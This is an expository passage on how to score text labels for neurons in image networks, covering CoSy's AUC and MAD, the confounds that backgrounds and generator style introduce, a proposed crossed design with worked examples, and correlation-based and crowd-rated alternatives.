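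These scores have little room to vary, because almost every generated image already activates the neuron more than almost every control. A score of 0.7 for a label on a hidden neuron could change much more from seed to seed. "Beer bottle" may be an example of this, since its images were the least alike of the six classes and its scores were the lowest and least stable. The seed check also did not vary the prompt or the generator, and Zaigrajew and colleagues later found that CoSy scores are sensitive to the generator.

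### Rankings of labelling methods

Kopf and colleagues used CoSy to compare methods that propose labels in different ways. MILAN, from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), uses a captioning model trained on people's descriptions of the image regions that activate neurons most. FALCON, from Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues' *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (2023), uses CLIP to match crops of strongly activating images to web captions, then drops words that also fit similar but weakly activating images. Oikarinen and Weng's *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) chooses the word from a list whose CLIP scores on a set of images best match the neuron's activations. INVERT, from Bykov, Kopf and colleagues' *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023), picks the annotated concept, or logical combination of concepts, with the highest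 AUC on photographs.

The main comparison covers MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on 50 randomly chosen neurons near the end of each of six networks. INVERT could use only single concepts. Each cell gives the average AUC, then the average MAD.

| Network and training photographs | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 3.85 | 0.93 / 3.23 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 / −0.08 | 0.95 / 4.98 | 0.96 / 4.62 |
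| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 1.29 | 0.89 / 1.67 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.95 / 4.59 | 0.73 / 2.70 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.82 / 2.52 | 0.85 / 2.21 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.65 / 1.11 | 0.92 / 3.73 | 0.94 / 3.54 |

MILAN scores far below INVERT and CLIP-Dissect on every network, and on several its labels do little better than random ones. The order of the other two depends on the score. INVERT has the higher AUC on four networks and ties on one, while CLIP-Dissect has the higher MAD on five. Kopf and colleagues point out that INVERT may have an advantage in AUC because it chooses its labels by AUC. Three of them, Kopf, Höhne and Bykov, also worked on INVERT.

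Most of the gaps in AUC between CLIP-Dissect and INVERT are also too small to tell the methods apart. On the ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, INVERT leads by 0.01, and each average has a standard error of about 0.01. The gap is well beyond chance only on two vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches). INVERT leads by 0.11 on ViT-B/16, and CLIP-Dissect leads by 0.22 on DINO ViT-S/8. The table therefore gives no general reason to prefer either method.

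A method's score also depends on the words it can choose from. Zaigrajew and colleagues noticed that CoSy had added the class names of ImageNet and Places365 to the methods' usual word lists, which raised the methods' scores. They repeated the test with the original lists, on 100 neurons per network. For the ResNet50 trained on Places365, INVERT's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.84 and CLIP-Dissect's from 0.92 to 0.89. INVERT could use only ImageNet's class names, so it had to describe the neurons of a scene network mostly with names of objects.

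The word list cannot be the whole explanation, because INVERT also dropped from 0.96 to 0.88 on the ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, even though its list still contained the ImageNet class names. The two tests used different samples of neurons, and other settings may have differed too. CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.84 over all the networks in the repeat test, slightly ahead of INVERT at 0.82.

Class names have a further advantage in this kind of test because most of them refer to concrete things that a generator can draw. They are also narrow, and according to Oikarinen and colleagues, AUC and MAD as CoSy uses them favour labels that are too narrow. Bykov and colleagues found that the label with the highest AUC in INVERT is usually a single class.

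### Abstract labels and early layers

MILAN often produces labels such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or "nothing". Kopf and colleagues think this probably contributed greatly to its low scores, because a text-to-image model has trouble turning such labels into images. A low score for "white areas" could mean that the neuron does not respond to white areas. It could also mean that SDXL drew something else, or drew only one kind of white area, such as a wall, when the neuron responds to snow.

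The control photographs can lower the score too. Suppose that a neuron responds only to white areas, that SDXL draws them perfectly, and that half of the control photographs contain white areas that activate the neuron just as strongly. A generated image would always activate the neuron more strongly than a control without white areas, but would activate it more strongly than a control with them only about half the time. The AUC would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, even though the label is exactly right. This effect is negligible for "coffee mug", because only 50 of the 50,000 controls belong to that class.

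Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that generators are limited in depicting abstract concepts and concepts missing from their training data. They suggest checking what a generator was trained on, or using a more specialised one. They also argue that if a label is hard to draw, the label is partly at fault, because people should be able to understand it. This is convincing for "nothing" and "similar patterns", which would not help anyone predict the neuron's activations. It is less convincing for "white areas", since anyone can tell whether a photograph has some.

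Independent evidence suggests that many MILAN labels are poor. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* itself reports failures, such as brass instruments described as noodle dishes, and vague labels, such as "similar color patterns". Oikarinen and Weng found that MILAN is sometimes very accurate but often too general or wrong.

MILAN does better when its labels are compared with people's descriptions of neurons. On an ImageNet-trained ResNet held out from the captioning model's training, its labels scored 0.35 for agreement with these descriptions, against 0.25 for Network Dissection's. The people describing each neuron saw the image regions that activated it most, and MILAN was trained to describe such regions. CoSy instead generates whole images and averages the activation over all positions. Even if a specific MILAN label such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects"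 is correct, those boundaries may occupy a thin strip of a generated image and raise the average very little. MILAN's low scores in CoSy are therefore due partly to its labels and partly to the limits on which labels CoSy can test.

Early layers raise the same difficulty, because neurons there tend to respond to simple patterns. Kopf and colleagues tested labels for 50 neurons in each of the four main layers of ResNet18 and in its output layer, this time including FALCON where it could be applied. Scores were generally higher in later layers, and this trend was clearer for MAD than for AUC. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT scored fairly high in all layers, while MILAN and FALCON stayed near an AUC of 0.5.

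The comparison was partly unfair to FALCON. Kalibhat and colleagues consider only about 20% of features explainable on their own, and FALCON normally skips the rest. This left too few neurons for a random sample of 50, so Kopf and colleagues switched off the filters and made FALCON label neurons it would usually skip. They also ran it with the filters on, which left 7 neurons in layer 2, 5 in layer 3 and 15 in layer 4. With them on, FALCON's MAD was still lower than that of CLIP-Dissect and INVERT.

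In the early layers, at least some of the low scores come from bad labels. Kopf and colleagues show feature visualizations for several neurons in layer 2. These images contain simple patterns, but the methods' labels mostly describe more complex things. Even a correct label might score poorly, though. Most control photographs contain diagonal lines, so the label "diagonal lines" would get a low AUC even for a neuron that responds to them, for the same reason as "white areas".

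A correct label may also get a low score if it is a very general word. For the classes "ladybug" and "pug", Kopf and colleagues generated 50 images each of the class and of every broader category above it, up to "entity". The similarity among the images did not depend on how broad the word was, although images of an entity should vary much more than images of a ladybug. Two classes are limited evidence, but if the result holds generally, 50 images of a broad concept such as "animal" cover only a small part of it, and a neuron that responds to animals missing from those images will get a low score for a correct label.

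Looking at the generated images can help to separate these cases. For example, Zaigrajew and colleagues found that their generator failed to draw the label "weighted axis", and they note that such failures are easy to spot in the pictures. This works less well in fields such as medical imaging, where Kopf and colleagues hope to apply CoSy next. Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that good generators may not exist for such fields, and someone without medical training may not notice that a generated scan lacks the abnormality named in the label.

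## Neurons that respond to background or style: Salient ImageNet and a worked example

The differences in background and style between CoSy's generated images and its control photographs distort a label's score only if the neuron responds to them. There is good evidence that many neurons respond to backgrounds and to objects that appear alongside the labelled one. The evidence that neurons respond to style is more mixed.

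### Salient ImageNet

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked people whether the neurons a network uses to classify images respond to the object itself or to something that appears with it. They call a visual feature *core* for a class if it is always part of the object, and *spurious* if it tends to appear with the object but is not part of it. For example, fingers are a spurious feature for the class "band aid".

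The neurons came from the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained to resist small image changes designed to fool it. Neurons in such networks tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise. The layer has 2,048 neurons, too many to check for every class, so Singla and Feizi chose the five that contributed most to each class. A neuron's contribution is its average activation on the images the network assigns to the class, multiplied by the weight connecting it to the class's output neuron.

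Five online workers judged each pair of a class and a neuron. They saw the five images of the predicted class that activated the neuron most, with heatmaps of where it responded and copies altered to raise its activation. The altered copies help when a heatmap covers two things. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the neuron responded to the wires. Another panel described the class and showed three photographs of it. The workers decided whether the neuron's feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of them chose a separate object or the background, Singla and Feizi counted the feature as spurious for that class.

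The study covered five features for each of 232 ImageNet classes, or 1,160 class-feature pairs. The workers judged 160 pairs (14%) spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) later extended the study to all 1,000 classes in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* and found 630 spurious pairs out of 5,000 (13%), spread over 357 classes.

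These percentages are shares of pairs, not of neurons. A neuron that is important for several classes can be core for some and spurious for others. Singla and colleagues show a neuron that probably responds to mountains. It is spurious for "ski", "alpine ibex" and "marmot" but core for "valley" and "volcano". "Mountain" would be a good label for this neuron. But a researcher who sees only the ski photographs that activate it may label it "ski", and a test with pictures of skis on mountain slopes would support that label.

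To check that the verdicts held beyond five images, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training photographs of each class that most activated the neuron and showed workers the top five and bottom five, with heatmaps. For 152 of the 160 spurious pairs (95%), most workers said that both groups highlighted the same feature. The larger study used a similar test on the top 260 photographs, and the figure was 87% for spurious pairs and 96% for core pairs.

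Singla and Feizi also tested whether an ordinary ResNet-50 relies on the spurious features. They added noise to the highlighted regions of the photographs and measured the drop in the network's accuracy. For "drake", a male duck, accuracy without noise was 95.4%. Noise on any one of the spurious features, such as the water, lowered it by at least 41.5 points, while noise on a core feature, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature.

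They added noise to the region instead of blacking it out because the network had never seen black patches in training. An unfamiliar patch could have lowered accuracy even if the network didn't rely on the water. Noise is unfamiliar too, but they added it to both core and spurious regions, so unfamiliarity alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one for "drake".

The study is more informative about backgrounds and accompanying objects than about style. A heatmap can highlight water, but it cannot isolate soft lighting or a glossy finish that covers the whole picture, and Singla and Feizi note that their method may miss features without a location. The noise test also measures the network's prediction rather than the activation of the neuron that the workers judged. Still, the study provides a list of likely confounds, and Zaigrajew and colleagues later used its protocol with generated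 images to look for biases.

### Swapped backgrounds and conflicting textures

Other experiments changed the background or texture directly and recorded which class the network predicted. The predicted class is the one whose output neuron has the highest activation, so a new background that changes the prediction must have changed the activations of output neurons.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of photographs in nine broad classes, such as "dog" and "vehicle", and pasted them onto other backgrounds. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 recognised 96.2% of the original photographs but only 76.3% of the objects on backgrounds from a random class. Part of this 20-point drop comes from traces left by cutting and pasting, so Xiao and colleagues also pasted objects onto backgrounds from other photographs of the same class. The network recognised 82.3% of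 these, which leaves about 6 points for the change in the background's class. Without these matched controls, the effect would have looked more than three times as large.

Across five ImageNet-trained networks, this gap ranged from 6 to 14 points. Xiao and colleagues also found that 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made a network predict the background's class.

Newer models still depend on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds that ranged from typical to very unusual for the object. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points from the most to the least typical backgrounds, and the downward trend held for all 35 models, including CLIP. Six representative models also predicted the missing object's class, out of 1,000 possible classes, in 13.3% of images from which a program had removed the object. But on a minority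 of backgrounds, more often human environments than nature scenes, accuracy rose as the object became less typical.

Texture is one component of style. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 22.1% of ResNet-50's answers and 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape.

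This experiment had a confound. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the texture filled the background as well as the object, so the picture contained far more elephant skin than cat. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised the measured preference for shape about as much as training networks on repainted images did.

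Burgert and colleagues avoided the conflict between cues by weakening one at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept only 28% when they cut each image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shapes. ConvNeXtV2, a newer network, kept 65% after the shuffling, and people kept 76%.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the original score is a ratio, which hides how often a network recognises either cue. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could answer with any class, their answers matched the shape in only 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. Models that answer questions in words lean more towards shape. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) measured shape preferences of about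 53% to 74% in such models, and rewording the question could move the figure between 49% and 72%. The role of texture varies so much with the network and the test that a result from one network is a poor guide to the neurons of another.

### Generated images and photographs with the same content

The most relevant evidence for tests like CoSy comes from comparing generated images with photographs of the same things. Sen Sarma and colleagues made this comparison for all 64 neurons in the layer, not only the 25 with confirmed labels, and repeated it with another network, another photograph collection and a newer generator, FLUX.1.

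| Network and photographs | Generator | Neurons with lower average activation, images from a prompt | Neurons with lower average activation, images from a prompt and the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3, SUN2012 | Stable Diffusion | 42 of 64 | 53 of 64 |
| ResNet50V2, ADE20K | Stable Diffusion | 38 of 64 | 37 of 64 |
| ResNet50V2, ADE20K | FLUX.1 | 34 of 64 | 31 of 64 |

In the second network, about half the neurons responded less to generated images and about half responded more, so generated images do not simply lower all activations. In each of the four comparisons, 14 to 17 of the 20 neurons with confirmed labels still responded less. Loss of fine detail may be part of the reason, since a medium blur of the original SUN2012 photographs lowered the activations of 37 of the 64 neurons in the first network.

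The output neurons that Kopf and colleagues tested showed a small difference in the opposite direction, so researchers cannot correct for the difference by subtracting the same amount from every score.

Generators also differ from one another. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, gave four recent generators the same prompts and trained a ResNet-50 to tell which one had made each image. It was right every time on prompts it had not seen in training. People choosing between two generators were right only 62.6% of the time, so looking at the images can't reliably rule out a difference in style.

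A network trained to identify an image's source could rely on traces that ordinary vision models do not pick up. Peng and colleagues therefore also tested two existing models, DINOv2 and CLIP, without retraining them. A simple classifier given only these models' activations identified the source in 89% and 91% of cases, against 25% by chance. The activations therefore contain information about the generator, although this does not show that any single neuron responds strongly to it. Activations may also contain information about whether an image is generated or real, since *Scientific Image Synthesis* (2026) found that generated and real scientific images formed separate clusters in a plot of their CLIP vectors.

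The generators also tended to draw different backgrounds. A classifier given only written descriptions of the backgrounds identified the generator in 71.8% of cases, even though the prompts had not specified these backgrounds. Images generated to test the label "mug" may therefore show mugs in different surroundings depending on the generator.

A network can perform well on generated images and poorly on photographs. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) describes a classifier, designed as a worst case, with an error rate of at most 0.5% on generated counterparts of ImageNet photographs and 99.25% on the photographs themselves. Among ordinarily trained networks, those that made fewer errors on the generated images also tended to make fewer on the photographs.

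### A counter neuron with the label "mug"

This example shows how much a background can add to a label's score. Suppose a neuron responds to kitchen counters but not to mugs. Its activation is 2 when an image shows a counter and 0 otherwise, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A researcher tests the label "mug" by comparing generated images of mugs, 90% of which include a counter, with a control set of ordinary photographs, 10% of which include one.

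The mean activation is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for the concept images and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for the controls. The control activations have a variance of 1 from the noise plus 2² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36 from the counters, so their standard deviation is √1.36, or about 1.17.

MAD = (1.8 − 0.2) / 1.17 ≈ 1.37

The AUC depends on which image in a pair shows a counter. The difference between two noise values has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. On average, the activation for an image with a counter is therefore 2/1.41 = 1.41 standard deviations higher than for an image without one, and it is the higher of the two 92.1% of the time.

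| Image with a counter | Share of pairs | Chance that the concept image has the higher activation |
|---|---|---|
| Concept image only | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.921 |
| Both or neither | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.5 |
| Control image only | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.079 |

AUC = 0.81 × 0.921 + 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.079 ≈ 0.84

The label "mug" scores fairly well for a neuron that does not respond to mugs. The correct label, "kitchen counter", scores only slightly better, with a MAD of 1.54 and an AUC of 0.88 if every image generated for it shows a counter. Generating more images would not help, because the scores would converge to the same values.

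Testing a random label would not expose the error either. Images of submarines seldom include kitchen counters, so "submarine" would get an AUC of about 0.46. The researcher might conclude that the test works, since the random label fails and "mug" passes.

Matched controls do expose it. Suppose the researcher generates kitchen scenes without mugs, and 90% of them include a counter, the same share as in the mug images. The mean activation is then 1.8 in both sets, so MAD is 0 and AUC is 0.5, apart from chance variation. But the match has to be close. If only 70% of the kitchen scenes include a counter, MAD is 0.29 and AUC is 0.58, and the researcher might conclude that the neuron responds weakly to mugs. Checking how many images in each set include a counter is therefore safer than relying on the prompt.

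Marking which images show a counter also makes it possible to control for the background without any new images. With 50 generated mugs and 50,000 photographs, about 45 of the mug images and 5,000 of the photographs would show a counter. Comparing only these two groups gives an AUC of about 0.5. Someone has to mark the counters, and the researcher has to think of counters in the first place, but heatmaps like those in Salient ImageNet can suggest what to mark.

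### Studio light and blurred backgrounds

Style can cause the same error. Suppose a neuron ignores both mugs and counters but responds to soft studio light or a blurred background. If most generated mugs have this look and few control photographs do, "mug" again gets a high score. Testing a random label reveals the problem only if the generator gives the same look to everything. If it draws mugs as studio close-ups but submarines as wide, sharp views of the sea, the test misses the problem because "submarine" gets a low score.

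Controls matched for background may still differ in style. A generated kitchen without a mug is likely to be a wide view with everything in sharp focus, while the picture of the mug is a close-up with a blurred counter behind it. A better control would be a bowl on the same counter, from the same distance and in the same light. The bowl also takes the mug's place, so a neuron that responds to any small object in the middle of the picture would not pass as a mug neuron.

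Zaigrajew and colleagues vary the camera angle and lighting in their prompts, which can weaken the link between a concept and one particular look. But varying the prompt cannot remove traces that the generator leaves in every image. Selecting photographs, as with the counters, doesn't solve this either, because no photograph has the generator's traces.

An unfamiliar style can also lower the score of a correct label. Suppose that a neuron's activation rises by 2 when an image shows a mug but falls by 1.5 when the image is generated. The generated mugs then have a mean activation of 0.5, and the control photographs have a mean of about 0 if very few of them show mugs. The correct label gets a MAD of only 0.5 and an AUC of 0.64. Generated controls without mugs would have a mean of −1.5, which would restore the difference of 2 and raise the AUC to 0.92.

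Whole networks can show large drops of this kind. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet photographs in the style of random paintings, a ResNet-50's top-five accuracy fell from 92.9% to 16.4%. In *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025), VGG16's top-three accuracy was 83.4% on real cat and dog images but only 14.7% on synthetic ones. Part of that drop may come from badly drawn animals, because the synthetic images were not copies of the real ones. Still, a "cat" neuron in such a network could get a low score on synthetic cats even if it responds well to photographs of cats.

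Matched controls cannot correct every error of this kind. The generator's style might weaken the neuron's response to the mug itself, so that a photographed mug adds 2 to the response but a generated one adds only 0.5. If so, comparing generated images with and without the mug will show a difference of only 0.5. The researcher needs photographs with and without mugs to discover the stronger response.

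### The crossed design

A crossed design separates these effects by including every combination of concept, background and style. In the mug example, the images vary in whether they show a mug, whether they show a counter, and whether they are photographs or generated, which gives eight groups. The table shows the average activations of four imaginary neurons for each group. The first neuron responds to counters and the second to the generator's style. The third responds to mugs, but less to generated ones, and the fourth responds to a mug only when there is also a counter.

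| Mug | Counter | Source | Counter neuron | Style neuron | Mug neuron, weaker on generated images | Mug-on-counter neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Photograph | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Yes | No | Photograph | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| No | Yes | Photograph | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No | No | Photograph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | Generated | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Yes | No | Generated | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
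| No | Yes | Generated | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| No | No | Generated | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A test with generated mugs and ordinary photographs mainly compares generated mugs on counters with photographs that show neither a mug nor a counter. In this example, the difference is 2 for the counter, style and mug-on-counter neurons, but only 0.5 for the mug neuron, which best deserves the label "mug".

To find the effect of the mug, the researcher subtracts the average of the four groups without mugs from the average of the four groups with mugs. The result is 0 for the counter neuron and the style neuron, 1.25 for the mug neuron and 1 for the mug-on-counter neuron. These averages can hide differences between backgrounds or sources, so the researcher should also calculate the effect separately for each one. For the mug neuron, the effect is 2 in photographs and 0.5 in generated images. For the mug-on-counter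 neuron, it is 2 with a counter and 0 without one, so "mug on a counter" would be a better label than "mug".

With 50 images per group, the design needs 400 images for one label. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the images are independent, the standard error is 0.1 for the overall effect of the mug and 0.2 for the difference between its effects in photographs and in generated images. This is precise enough to measure the effects in the example. But images from one prompt tend to resemble each other, so the real standard errors would probably be larger.

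Half of the 400 images are generated. That is four times as many per label as in CoSy, so generation takes about four times as long. Someone also has to check the generated images, because a generator may add a counter even when the prompt excludes one.

The photographs are harder to obtain, because each label needs 200 and some combinations are rare. COCO-Stuff, for example, has too few photographs of skis without a person to fill even one group of 50. Editing the person out of other photographs can help fill the group, but it may introduce other changes.

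Each additional factor with two values doubles the number of groups, so adding blurred and sharp backgrounds would require 16 groups, or 800 images. A researcher who wants to screen many labels could start with only the four generated groups, which need 200 images. These would expose the counter neuron, and also the style neuron, since every image comes from the same generator. They would not show how strongly a neuron responds to photographed mugs, so the researcher would still need to check a low score with photographs before rejecting the label.

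## Scoring a label over a whole photograph collection

A crossed design can require making or finding 400 images for a single label. The main alternative uses a large photograph collection, so it needs no isolated concept images. A researcher runs the collection through the network, has people or a model judge how well each photograph fits the label, and compares these judgements with the neuron's activations, usually by computing a correlation score. The score is 1 if activation rises in a perfect linear relationship with fit, 0 if the two have no linear relationship, and negative if activation tends to fall as fit rises.

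### Computing the correlation score

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) adapts this test from work on language models. It uses SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to compute a vector for each photograph and each label. A formula converts the similarity between a photograph's vector and a label's into an estimated probability that the photograph shows the concept. Oikarinen and Weng chose the formula's two constants to match ImageNet's class names and the broader categories above them. Each label gets its own probability, so one photograph can fit both "cup" and "table".

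The score is the average of this product over all the photographs:

(activation − mean activation) / SD of activations × (fit − mean fit) / SD of fit

A photograph raises the score if its activation and its fit to the label are both above average or both below. It lowers the score if it activates the neuron strongly but does not fit the label.

Oikarinen and Weng compute the score on photographs that they did not use to choose the label. They also propose labels with one SigLIP model and judge them with another, since a single model could make the same mistake about a word in both steps. *DUNE* (2026) takes the same precautions with two newer SigLIP models. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) correlates activations position by position within images. This requires a judge that can locate objects, and the paper rejects GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, because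 it could not locate them precisely.

The score covers the whole range of activations, whereas many labelling methods use only the highest. To measure how much the lower activations matter, Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron in a ResNet-50 to 0 in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on 50,000 photographs. The 100 photographs that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect on average. The top 10% accounted for 31% and the top half for 77%. Strongly activating photographs matter more individually, about eight times as much as average for the top 100, but they are too few to make up most of the effect.

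A neuron can also respond to different things at different strengths. One neuron in the last block of that network responds strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. Generated pictures of skiing would probably give the label "skiing" a high score without showing that the neuron also responds to dog-like animals.

### Dogs and spaniels

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs show dogs and that 20 of the dogs are spaniels. A neuron's activation is 1 for every photograph of a dog and 0 for the other photographs. The correct label, "dog", has an AUC and a correlation of 1.

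For the label "spaniel", the 20 spaniel photographs are the concept images and the other 980 photographs are the controls. Each spaniel photograph activates the neuron more than the 900 photographs without dogs and exactly as much as the 80 photographs of other dogs. The AUC is 900/980, or about 0.92, if ties count as failures, and about 0.96 if ties get half credit.

The correlation is much lower. The neuron is active on 10% of the photographs, the label fits 2%, and both are true of 2%. For yes-or-no values like these, the correlation is the share with both minus the product of the two separate shares, divided by the two standard deviations:

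(0.02 − 0.1 × 0.02) / (√(0.1 × 0.9) × √(0.02 × 0.98)) = 0.018 / (0.3 × 0.14) ≈ 0.43

The 80 other dogs cause the drop, because they activate the neuron without fitting the label. They hardly affect the AUC, since they are only 8% of the controls. Adding 9,000 photographs without dogs would raise the AUC to 0.99, although "spaniel" would be just as wrong as before. The correlation would be 0.45, almost unchanged.

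Generated concept images make the two labels even harder to tell apart. Suppose a researcher generates pictures for "dog" and for "spaniel" and uses all 1,000 photographs as controls, as in CoSy. The neuron's activation is 1 on every generated picture, so both labels get an AUC of 0.90 and a MAD of 3. A researcher can learn from concept images that a concept activates the neuron, but not what else activates it. LINE has the same limit, because Zaigrajew and colleagues score a label by the neuron's mean activation on images generated from it.

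Control images can at least reveal a possible problem with a label. In web-image tests by Sen Sarma and colleagues, 53% of the control images activated the neuron labelled "snowy mountain".

### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues put these scores into a common framework. Each test of a label produces two lists with one entry per image. One list records the neuron's activation, and the other records how well the image fits the label. A score compares the two lists. Tests also differ in who or what judges the fit, whether they use whole images or single pixels, and which image collection they use. CoSy, for example, uses whole images and counts an image as fitting only if the generator made it from the label.

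The framework covers evaluations from 19 studies. Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 scores with two tests, both of which make a correct label worse and should therefore lower a reliable score. The missing-labels test removes the label from a random half of the images that fit it, which imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "spaniel" for a dog neuron. The extra-labels test adds the label to random other images until twice as many have it, which imitates a label that is too broad, such as "animal".

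They ran the tests on eight sets of units from vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A score passed if, in every test, it fell noticeably for more than 90% of the neurons. For some of the scores, the table gives the average share of real neurons for which the score fell. Recall is the share of strongly activating images that fit the label, and accuracy is the share of all images on which neuron and label agree.

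| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% | Too lenient to narrow labels |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | Too lenient to narrow labels |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Too lenient to broad labels |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails both |

Oikarinen and colleagues call CoSy's version of AUC "inverse AUC" because they use "AUC" for a version that swaps the roles of neuron and label. That version fails the extra-labels test. Cosine similarity, the F1-score (which always ranks labels in the same order as IoU) and AUPRC (which suits rare categories) also pass both tests.

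Most of the failures occur because the concepts are rare. If a simulated neuron matches a concept found in 10% of the images, removing half the labels lowers the AUC from 1 to 0.97, because some images that activate the neuron now count as controls. When the concept is in only 0.1% of the images, as each ImageNet class is, the images that lost their labels are a tiny part of the controls and the AUC falls by 0.0003. The correlation falls from 1 to about 0.7 in both cases.

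Recall also fails, because it ignores every image that does not activate the neuron strongly. Images of cats and horses therefore cannot count against the label "animal" for a neuron that responds only to dogs. Many earlier studies measured something close to recall, because they showed people only the most strongly activating images and asked whether a label fitted them.

Errors in real labels are rarely random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an ImageNet network, using real categories that were narrower or broader. The results were similar. With a narrower category, the correlation fell for all the neurons tested, while AUC fell for 54% of them and MAD for 52%.

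A score can pass both tests and still be unreliable. Cosine similarity passes both, but adding a constant to all of a neuron's activations can ruin its ranking of labels. Correlation is unaffected because it subtracts the mean. In a further comparison, on units with known meanings, correlation also did best at ranking correct labels above wrong ones. It averaged 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.76 for CoSy's AUC and 0.70 for MAD. Most of the units tested were output units, though, and hidden neurons may behave differently.

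Leniency to narrow labels is partly an advantage in tests with generated images. The control photographs may contain the concept without being marked as containing it, as with "white areas", and a score that dropped sharply because of these missing marks would be too low for a correct label. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore suggest combining a generated-image test with one that penalises narrow labels, or having a model judge all the images, including the control photographs.

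### Ratings by people

People can replace SigLIP as judges, but rating a whole collection is expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that it would cost about $600 per label to have three online workers rate each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They reduced the cost to $0.72 by having two workers rate 90 photographs.

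Choosing the 90 photographs at random would not work, because a concept found in 0.1% of the collection has a 91% chance of being absent from the sample. Oikarinen and colleagues instead favoured photographs whose activation and SigLIP fit were both far from average. They then corrected for this choice, so that a photograph with 50 times the usual chance of selection counted one-fiftieth as much. Without this correction, correlation fails the extra-labels test when half the sample comes from the most strongly activating images. In their trials, the method needed about one-thirtieth as many ratings as random selection for the same precision.

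The workers also got about 13% of ratings wrong on five neurons with clear labels such as "lizard". At that rate, a worker who rated all 50,000 photographs for a concept found in 50 of them would correctly mark about 44 and wrongly mark about 6,500 others.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combined the ratings with a starting estimate of how likely the concept was to be present. When both workers say yes, a starting estimate of 1% rises to only 31%, while one of 50% rises to 98%. They analysed the results twice, once starting from 1% for every photograph and once from SigLIP's estimate.

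The study compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two ImageNet networks. The comparison covered 1,000 neuron-label pairs and cost $720. Two of the methods, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, also appeared in the CoSy comparison. Describe-and-Dissect uses language models to describe the images that activate a neuron most strongly, and MAIA is a language-model agent that can also generate and edit images. Linear Explanations (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts that predicts its activation over the whole range, but here it could use only one concept. The table shows the average correlations.

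| Method | ResNet-50, 1% start | ResNet-50, SigLIP start | ViT-B/16, 1% start | ViT-B/16, SigLIP start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because it was the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations. They suspect that the two methods based on language models produce labels that are too specific and vary more in quality.

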